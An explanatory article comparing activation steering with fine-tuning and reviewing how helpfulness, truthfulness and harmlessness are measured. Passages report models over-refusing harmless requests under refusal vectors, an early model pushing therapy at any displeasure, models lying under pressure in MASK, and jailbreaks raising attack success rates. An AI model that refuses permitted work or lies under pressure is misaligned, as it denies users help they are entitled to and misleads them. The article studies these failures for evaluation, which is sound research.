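# How steered and fine-tuned language models are tested for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

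## What is being compared when a steered model is set against a fine-tuned one?

Steering and fine-tuning are two ways to change how a language model behaves after its original training. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers use both methods to make a model more truthful, for example, or less willing to help with crimes. Both can also have side effects. A model that gets better at refusing dangerous requests may start to refuse harmless ones too, or get worse at arithmetic. Researchers look for side effects by testing whether the model is still helpful, truthful and harmless.

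### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes the probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has 32 layers.

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into next-token probabilities. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe the computation this way in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting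 it, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 to steer the model remains there for every later layer to use, unless one of them cancels it.

### Steering

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in a model's activations. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correspondence need not hold for every concept or model. Approximate structure is enough, as long as pushing along the direction has a predictable effect.

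One standard way to find a direction is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied to behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. They took multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end, recorded the activation at the letter, and averaged the differences:

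$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\right]$$

Here $p$ is a question from the dataset $D$, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two answer letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. Whatever the two runs share, such as topic and wording, cancels out. What remains is mostly the behaviour. The result $v$ is the steering vector, and while the model writes its answer the researcher adds it to the residual stream $x$ at every token after the user's prompt:

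$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal. The model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at strength 2, but explained why desserts make a poor diet when the strength was −2. Other methods intervene elsewhere in the model. Inference-time intervention, for example, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens).

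Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives the operation as

$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. The researcher applies this at every layer, since otherwise later layers can write the component back in. Ablation has no strength to tune, but it does need a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in another, while the behaviour under study survived. Different wording alone, then, is no sign of a side effect.

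Conditional steering adds the vector only for some prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compare the prompt's activations with a second vector that represents, for example, harmful requests, and steer only if the similarity passes a threshold. They added this condition because a plain refusal vector can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Under such a vector, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. It answered once the condition was added, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

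### Fine-tuning

The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further by also using people's judgements about which of several answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to earn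 a higher predicted reward on about 31,000 further prompts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, known as DPO, which needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces, starts from what RLHF is looking for: a model that earns a high reward $r$ without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage. For the best such model, $\pi^*$, the reward and the probabilities are tied together:

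$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is now the prompt, $y$ an answer, $Z(x)$ a term that depends only on the prompt, and $\beta$ a number that sets how costly it is to stray. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, $Z(x)$ drops out, and the quantity to minimise for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

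$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

with $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training thus raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the reference model. That built-in comparison acts as a brake on KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. The steering formula has no such term. Only the choice of $\alpha$ keeps a steered model close to the original.

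LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can do any of this training with fewer computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices of a rank-8 add-on have 65,536 in total.

### Where the two methods meet

Some changes to a model's activations can also be made by changing its weights. Many layers contain bias terms, which are constants added whatever the input. A steering vector of fixed strength is also a constant, so Li and colleagues wrote theirs into the bias terms of a Llama 2 model and released the result as an ordinary set of weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) generalizes this by classing steering as a kind of parameter update, related to LoRA. CAA as Panickssery and colleagues run it has no exact equivalent in bias terms, because it leaves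 the prompt's tokens unsteered and a bias term would affect them too. Ablation can also be done through the weights. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) describes how to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along the unwanted direction.

Steering vectors can also be made from fine-tuned models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vectors by giving the same prompts to a fine-tuned model and its original, then averaging the difference in activations.

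Representation tuning falls between steering and fine-tuning. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) found an honesty vector in Llama 2 13B Chat in the usual way, by contrasting true and false answers. Rather than add the vector at run time, Ackerman fine-tuned the model with a loss that penalised activations in layers 11 to 17 for pointing away from it, plus a lighter ordinary loss on the output tokens to keep the text coherent. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had already compared a trained variant, LoRRA, with plain vector addition. In Ackerman's test on 20 morally ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the representation-tuned model more honest than the original on 65% and less honest on 15%. It rated the steered model more honest on 60% and less honest on 20%, and a model with ordinary fine-tuning on true answers more honest on 30% and less honest on 30%. These samples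 are tiny, and the gap between steering and representation tuning was not statistically significant even with a second set of prompts added. The representation-tuned model predicted ordinary text as well as before, but it seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small changes, steering and fine-tuning have closely related effects on a layer's output. The paper's own steering method came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. This result does not carry over to CAA, because the paper's method was trained on a fine-tuning objective and its shift depends on the input, whereas a CAA vector is an untrained average that is the same for every token. The paper's method also differs from fine-tuning in that steering at a layer's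 output shifts both what the layer computes and what it merely passes along, while fine-tuning can change the first without the second. When comparing side effects, where a change came from and whether it adapts to the input therefore matter more than whether it is stored in the weights.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The three qualities come from Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless:

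- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details that it needs, and redirects a request that rests on a mistake.
- An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities or knowledge.
- A harmless one avoids offensive and discriminatory output and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb.

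They described the criteria as subjective and expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between them. The criteria can conflict even when only one user is involved, since that user may not like an honest answer. The conflicts are harder to resolve when they involve other people, because helping a would-be bomber harms someone else.

Their "honest" combines two properties that later work separates. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, or nearly so, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. A model that has absorbed a popular myth and repeats it is honest but untruthful. A model that gives the right answer when asked neutrally, and the opposite answer when told to play a salesman, is dishonest. A system that says nothing has both properties, which is one reason to test helpfulness alongside them.

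*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by asking models for facts neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. It counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it consistently when not under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Papers on steering use "honesty" and "truthfulness" loosely. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, measures truthfulness because it scores answers against the facts, but Askell and colleagues used it to assess honesty, and Ackerman tested an "honesty" vector on it.

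### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the ability a model loses when it is made better behaved. Askell and colleagues tested for one by putting 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each task. The conversations made their smaller models write worse Python code, but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters write better code. The models did slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage, and the drop did not depend much on model size.

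Training with human feedback caused a clearer loss of capability in InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed much of the loss by mixing in updates on the original training text, and their contractors liked the resulting model just as well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that large models trained with human feedback beat plain ones on virtually all capability tests. The loss depends on the training recipe and probably on model size, so a figure from one small model is weak evidence about a large one.

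### What differs in a test

With one steering vector, a researcher can run the same benchmark at ten values of the steering strength $\alpha$ and plot how truthfulness rises and helpfulness falls. Fine-tuning produces one fixed model per training run, so trying another value of $\beta$ or another mix of data requires another run. A typical comparison therefore sets one steering strength, chosen from several, against a single fine-tuned model, and the outcome can depend on who chose the strength and what they were trying to maximise. Li and colleagues offer no theory of the best strength and advise users to find it by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range of multipliers after seeing that larger ones spoiled the text.

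Steering also needs little data. Li and colleagues could find their directions with as few as 40 samples, while InstructGPT used tens of thousands of prompts. This comparison somewhat overstates steering's advantage, because narrow fine-tuning doesn't take much data or computing time either. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors, and computed a steering vector in under five minutes on one. Steering also requires a search for the layer and strength that work.

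Panickssery's and Ackerman's experiments both used Llama 2 Chat, which had been through RLHF before it was steered. Such studies compare a fine-tuned chat model plus a vector with the same chat model plus more training. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can try it only on models whose weights are public. Almost all the evidence comes from open models of roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters.

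## Which tests measure helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness?

Researchers usually look for side effects with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or requests with an agreed way of scoring the answers. They run the same benchmark before and after changing the model and compare the scores. Each benchmark covers only a small part of the quality it is meant to measure, and some of the most popular have known flaws.

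### Helpfulness

Some tests of helpfulness measure capability, using tasks with right and wrong answers. MMLU and ARC both use multiple-choice questions, MMLU from 57 academic subjects and ARC from school science exams. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. The model writes out its working, and a program compares the final number with the correct one. IFEval's prompts include instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Under its strict rule, a response counts as correct only if it follows every such instruction in the prompt.

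Few people use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers also test models on open-ended instructions. AlpacaEval has 805 varied requests, and a judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) picks the better of two answers to each. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares each steered model with its unsteered version, so a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which a judge model grades from 1 to 10. On both tests, a fluent answer with a factual error can still score well.

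Open-ended tests also take more computing power to run. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered two Gemma models toward 500 concepts. They ran MMLU for all 500, but ran IFEval and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, for only 50 to limit the computing required.

### Why multiple-choice scores can hold while written answers get worse

Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by checking which answer letter the model gives the highest probability as the next token. The score depends only on how the letters rank. Suppose the original model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%. After steering, these might fall to 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, with nearly all the remaining probability on the first word of a refusal. A still ranks highest, so the model's accuracy is unchanged, but in conversation it would almost always refuse.

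*My Answer is C* (2024) compares first-token scores with the answers instruction-tuned models wrote and reports a large mismatch, which matters most on sensitive questions that models tend to refuse. First-token scoring can also understate a model's ability. In *Look at the Text* (2024), models generally scored higher on MMLU when the researchers used the written answer instead of the first token.

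A steering vector can also disrupt a long answer more than a short one. A first-token score depends on one token, but in a 300-token answer the vector can distort any of the 300, and each odd word becomes part of the input for the next.

Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave Qwen2.5-7B hard problems from MATH and checked its free-form answers with a rule-based program. They measured how well other scoring methods agreed with that check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85% of its errors the model got credit for a problem it could not solve without the options. When a small language model compared the free-form answer with the reference answer, agreement was 0.97.

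Multiple-choice tests of truthfulness can also miss damage to steered models. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing where in LLaMA 7B to apply inference-time intervention, and all three scored between 28.3% and 28.8% on such a test. Their cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, ranged from 2.19 to 4.01, against 2.16 for the unsteered model. The method with the highest cross-entropy had badly damaged the model.

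Steering can also work on multiple-choice questions but fail in open-ended answers. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) reports that CAA made a model more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction, on multiple-choice questions but not when it wrote its own answers. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports a milder gap on ten tasks about social bias. All models scored lower without the answer options, but steering still helped.

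Multiple-choice scores fall when a model is severely damaged. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), one CAA vector lowered average accuracy on MMLU, ARC and a commonsense test from 70.7% to 62.3% in two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Combining CAA vectors lowered it to 41.6%. A large drop is therefore good evidence of damage, though a steady score is only weak evidence that the model is unharmed.

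In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), vectors that made the models easier to talk into harmful answers typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by less than 5%. One of the models scored 22.0% on MMLU before any steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score could hardly have shown a loss of ability.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard truthfulness test in research on steering. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. The questions target false statements that models learn because people often write them. The researchers chose 437 of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and throwing out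 those it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without that filter.

In the main track, generation, the model writes a full-sentence answer. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful, and a model that gave only that answer would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also score informativeness, whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Their best model, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

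The main metric in Li and colleagues' work multiplies the two scores:

$$\text{true*informative} = \text{truthfulness} \times \text{informativeness}$$

A model that only gives evasive answers now scores zero, but the product doesn't show which factor changed. A model that is 90% truthful and 60% informative scores 54%, and so does one that is 60% truthful and 90% informative. Of the three steering variants above, the most truthful (55.3%) had a true\*informative score of 39.2%. Another was truthful on only 45.1% of questions but scored 42.3% because more of its answers were informative.

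In the multiple-choice track, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each reference answer. MC1 compares one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, and the model gets the point if it assigns the correct answer the highest probability. The MC2 score is the share of probability the model assigns to all the true answers combined.

Steering papers differ in which of these formats they use, and some have added others. *Where to Steer* (2026) uses written answers. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) and *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) both offer the model one true and one false answer, but they read its choice differently.

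| Work | The model's task | What earns the point | Guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, generation | Write an answer | Judge models find it true and informative | – |
| Li and colleagues, multiple choice | Assign a probability to each reference answer | The true answer ranks first | About a fifth |
| *Where to Steer* | Write an answer | The score is "steerability", not a share of true answers | – |
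| *Don't Lose Focus* | Choose between A and B | The right letter has the higher next-token score | Half |
| Siu and colleagues | Choose between two answers | The written text contains the right choice | Half |

These numbers cannot be compared. A score of 45% is well above chance under MC1 but below chance when there are only two answers. Even for one model and one intervention, the format can change how large the effect looks. When Li and colleagues steered Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, its true\*informative score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, while its multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Public leaderboards are a poor basis for comparison for the same reason. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, for example, preserves the results of 150 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but these are MC1 scores.

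Papers also differ in how closely they fit the method to the test. Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA for models whose prompts and settings had not been tuned on its questions, and suspected that showing a model examples from it would overstate the model's truthfulness elsewhere. Steering papers often use TruthfulQA data anyway. Li and colleagues used some of the questions to find their directions and tested on the rest, and *Don't Lose Focus* builds its vectors from TruthfulQA answer pairs. Although the test questions were new, the methods had been built from questions in the same style, which probably raises their scores.

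### Criticism of TruthfulQA

Many of the wrong options in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are paraphrases of one another. For example, the options for a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, so both of these must be wrong. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that someone using simple rules like this could answer 79.6% of the questions correctly without reading them.

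Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with the two-answer version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They doubted that models had exploited the flaw, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, since random guessing also scores far higher with two options. The close correlation between old and new scores is somewhat better evidence.

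The new version can also be gamed. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it reached 83% on pairs it had not trained on. The same method reached 39% on MMLU. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% using only six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is due to the subject matter, because "no" is often the right answer to a question about a myth.

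Namjoo and colleagues then cut the 790 pairs to 476, on which the six features do barely better than chance. Fourteen open models kept nearly the same ranking on the shorter test (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the shortcut probably has little effect on how ordinary models rank. It is a bigger concern for anything built from the answers, such as a classifier or a steering vector. On a special test set where the surface cues pointed the wrong way, five of nine classifiers did significantly better after training on the cleaned pairs than on the full set. A steering vector computed from true and false answers could likewise push a model toward "No".

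The test is also narrow, with no long articles or extended conversations. Evans and colleagues note that the most capable models now often score highest, so a good score partly reflects knowledge.

### Newer tests of honesty and factual accuracy

MASK puts models under pressure to lie. Unlike TruthfulQA, it gives a way to tell whether a model that says something false "knows" better. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses MASK to test steering and lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that contains a falsehood.

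A model could also get a perfect honesty score on MASK by answering "No comment" to every question, because Ren and colleagues define the score as one minus the share of lies and don't count evasion as lying. They do report evasion separately. In their trial, a system prompt asking for honesty raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points, and LoRRA, the trained form of representation engineering, raised it by 6.6. For the 13B model, the gains were 8.8 and 13.1 points, respectively. It is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of each gain came from telling the truth and how much from evasion.

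SimpleQA measures evasion better because its grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions with a single answer, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. If steering makes a model evasive, more responses are marked not attempted, and if it makes the model more accurate, more are marked correct.

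The usual summary is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. Wei and colleagues point out that this rewards a weak model for guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. They suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead, which can change how models rank. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and left the rest unanswered. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 against 35.0, but if each wrong answer loses one point, Claude scores higher, at −7.2 against −22.6.

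SimpleQA covers only short answers, and about 3% of its questions have faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrects labels, removes duplicates and balances the topics to produce a set of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA is also hard for small models. GPT-4o mini got only 8.6% right, so steering can't lower the accuracy of a similarly able model by much.

### Harmlessness

The main measure of harmlessness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. JailbreakBench has 100 such requests, HarmBench has 510, and SALAD-Bench has many more. A judge model usually decides whether a response is harmful.

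The rate depends heavily on how researchers make the request. Siu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B plainly harmful questions from SALAD-Bench, and it answered fewer than 5%. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) gave the same model requests from JailbreakBench, most of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The unsteered model's attack success rate averaged 24.5% and reached 43.5% under the most effective attack. If a steering paper tests only plain requests, the rate starts so close to zero that steering can hardly lower it.

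A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses everything, or one so damaged that it writes nonsense. Researchers therefore pair it with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench has about 80,000 such prompts, all model-written, including a harder subset of about 1,000.

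Suppose a researcher gives three versions of a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

| Version | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 4 |
| Steered moderately | 6 | 15 |
| Steered until it refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

The last version is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%, but it would rank best in a paper that reported only the attack success rate, which is 0%.

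Whether the moderate version is better than the original depends on how often its users make harmful requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the moderate version answers 14 fewer harmful ones than the original and refuses 1,089 more harmless ones. The second number is too high if the harmless test prompts sound more dangerous than ordinary requests, as XSTest's do. Li and Kasneci address this by adding 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Results from small test sets are also imprecise. If 6 out of 100 answers are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

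### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A benchmark can reveal damage only in what it tests. Cross-entropy and KL divergence measure how much a change has disturbed a model overall, without using test questions.

To compute cross-entropy, a researcher runs the model on $N$ tokens of existing text and records the probability $p$ it gives to each token that actually comes next:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

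Lower cross-entropy (CE) is better. Many papers report perplexity, $e^{\text{CE}}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Li and colleagues' comparison of three variants, the unsteered model's cross-entropy of 2.16 means a perplexity of about 9, and the worst variant's 4.01 means about 55. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity stayed close to normal at steering strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and got significantly worse only from 0.8 upward. However, false statements can still have low perplexity if they are fluent.

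KL divergence compares the changed model with the original instead of with existing text. For next-token probabilities $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{s} P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

where $s$ runs over every possible token. If the original model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%, and the steered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23 with the original as $P$ and 0.31 with the steered model as $P$. Papers that put the models in a different order are therefore not reporting the same quantity.

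Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength for which the KL divergence between the steered and original models averages more than 0.1 on ordinary instructions. They measure it only at the last token of the prompt, so they can miss an answer that starts normally and then drifts. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Li and Kasneci partly avoid this problem by adding up only the terms for words that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot", which shows whether steering has made refusals more or less likely.

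Cross-entropy and KL divergence both depend on the text the researcher picks, which can tilt a comparison between steering and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues alternated the truthfulness training of their fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with further training on Open Web Text, a collection of web pages, because both measures rose drastically without it. They then measured both models on text from the same collection. The fine-tuned model had a cross-entropy of 2.10 and a KL divergence of 0.01, against 2.48 and 0.40 for the steered one, which makes fine-tuning look as if it has almost no side effects.

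## How do human and model judges decide which answers are better?

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so a program can't check whether a steered or fine-tuned model still writes a good letter or gives sensible advice. Researchers sometimes ask people to judge the answers, but more often they use a language model as the judge, because human labels are expensive.

### Comparing and rating answers

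In a paired comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's result is its number of wins, ties and losses against another model. This result is only relative, since a model can win most of its comparisons even when both models write badly.

A judge using a rating scale scores each answer on its own. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use scores from 0 to 2 for how strongly a steered answer expresses the intended concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. They combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a gibberish answer scores zero even if it strongly expresses the concept. The drawback of rating scales is that people use them differently, so one rater's 1 may be another's 2.

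Judges should also be blind, meaning that they don't know which model wrote which answer. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), reviewers saw a steered and an unsteered output in random order, without knowing which was steered or how strongly, and chose the one that showed more of a concept. About half the time, they were asked for the opposite of the concept instead. For a vector that pushed toward formal writing, for example, they would be asked which output was less formal. A reviewer who always chose the steered output because it seemed odd would therefore agree with the steering only about half the time.

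Even careful judges disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. With two options and 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa is about 0.26. A model judge that agrees with people 63% of the time on such a task may therefore be no worse than another person.

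### Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately

The same Anthropic project had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and choose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and the researchers dropped the weakest ones, so the data contain no ties.

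To compare several models at once, the researchers converted win rates into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If models A and B have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the predicted share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each model got one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

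Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward models trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. For example, a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness usually gave the higher score to the more harmful of two responses. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both.

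A single overall preference hides this conflict. Suppose a steered model is compared with the original model on 90 ordinary prompts and 10 dangerous ones. It wins on 60 of the ordinary prompts and loses on all 10 dangerous ones, for a total of 60 to 40 in its favour. A second steered model that wins on 54 ordinary prompts and 6 dangerous ones would have the same total, although it beats the original on both kinds. The total also depends on the mix of prompts. With 50 of each kind and the same win rates, the first model would lose by about 33 to 67.

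Anthropic had workers pick the more harmful response, so models could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to reply well to a dangerous request. Some early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers now advise others to have workers pick the better response instead.

Preferences are also a poor measure of truthfulness. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

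### A hybrid method judged by people

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, asked people to compare their method with DPO and PPO. The method, representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), uses activation differences as steering does, but trains them into the weights. The single-model version has three steps:

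1. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the researchers train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One instruction describes a good, respectful and honest assistant, and the other a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. The model learns to give preferred answers under the first and rejected answers under the second.
2. They run the same question $q$ and answer $r$ through this model under each instruction, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and subtract the activations at every token:

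$$v_l = A_l(p^+, q, r) - A_l(p^-, q, r)$$

3. They train a LoRA add-on for the starting model, so that its activations in the middle layers match the original ones plus a multiple of this difference. The quantity to minimize is

$$\left\| A_l^{\text{LoRA}} - \left(A_l^{\text{base}} + \alpha v_l\right) \right\|_2$$

with $\alpha$ set to 5. A second version replaces the single model in step 1 with two, one trained on preferred answers and one on rejected answers.

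The finished RAHF model runs like any other model with a LoRA add-on, with no outside changes to its activations. Its training target also varies from token to token, unlike a CAA vector. RAHF's results are therefore weak evidence of how well plain steering would work. LoRRA, the paper's closest method to plain steering, skips the preference training in step 1. It averaged 4.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 5.51 for single-model RAHF.

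Six volunteers each compared 100 dialogues, making 600 judgements in total. The paper reports six pairings, comparing each of two versions of RAHF with three alternatives. The results of each pairing add up to 100, so each is probably based on about 100 judgements. The single-model version had 41 wins, 38 ties and 21 losses against DPO, and 88 wins, 11 ties and 1 loss against PPO.

With $w$ and $l$ as the shares of wins and losses and $n$ as the number of judgements, the standard error of the lead is

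$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

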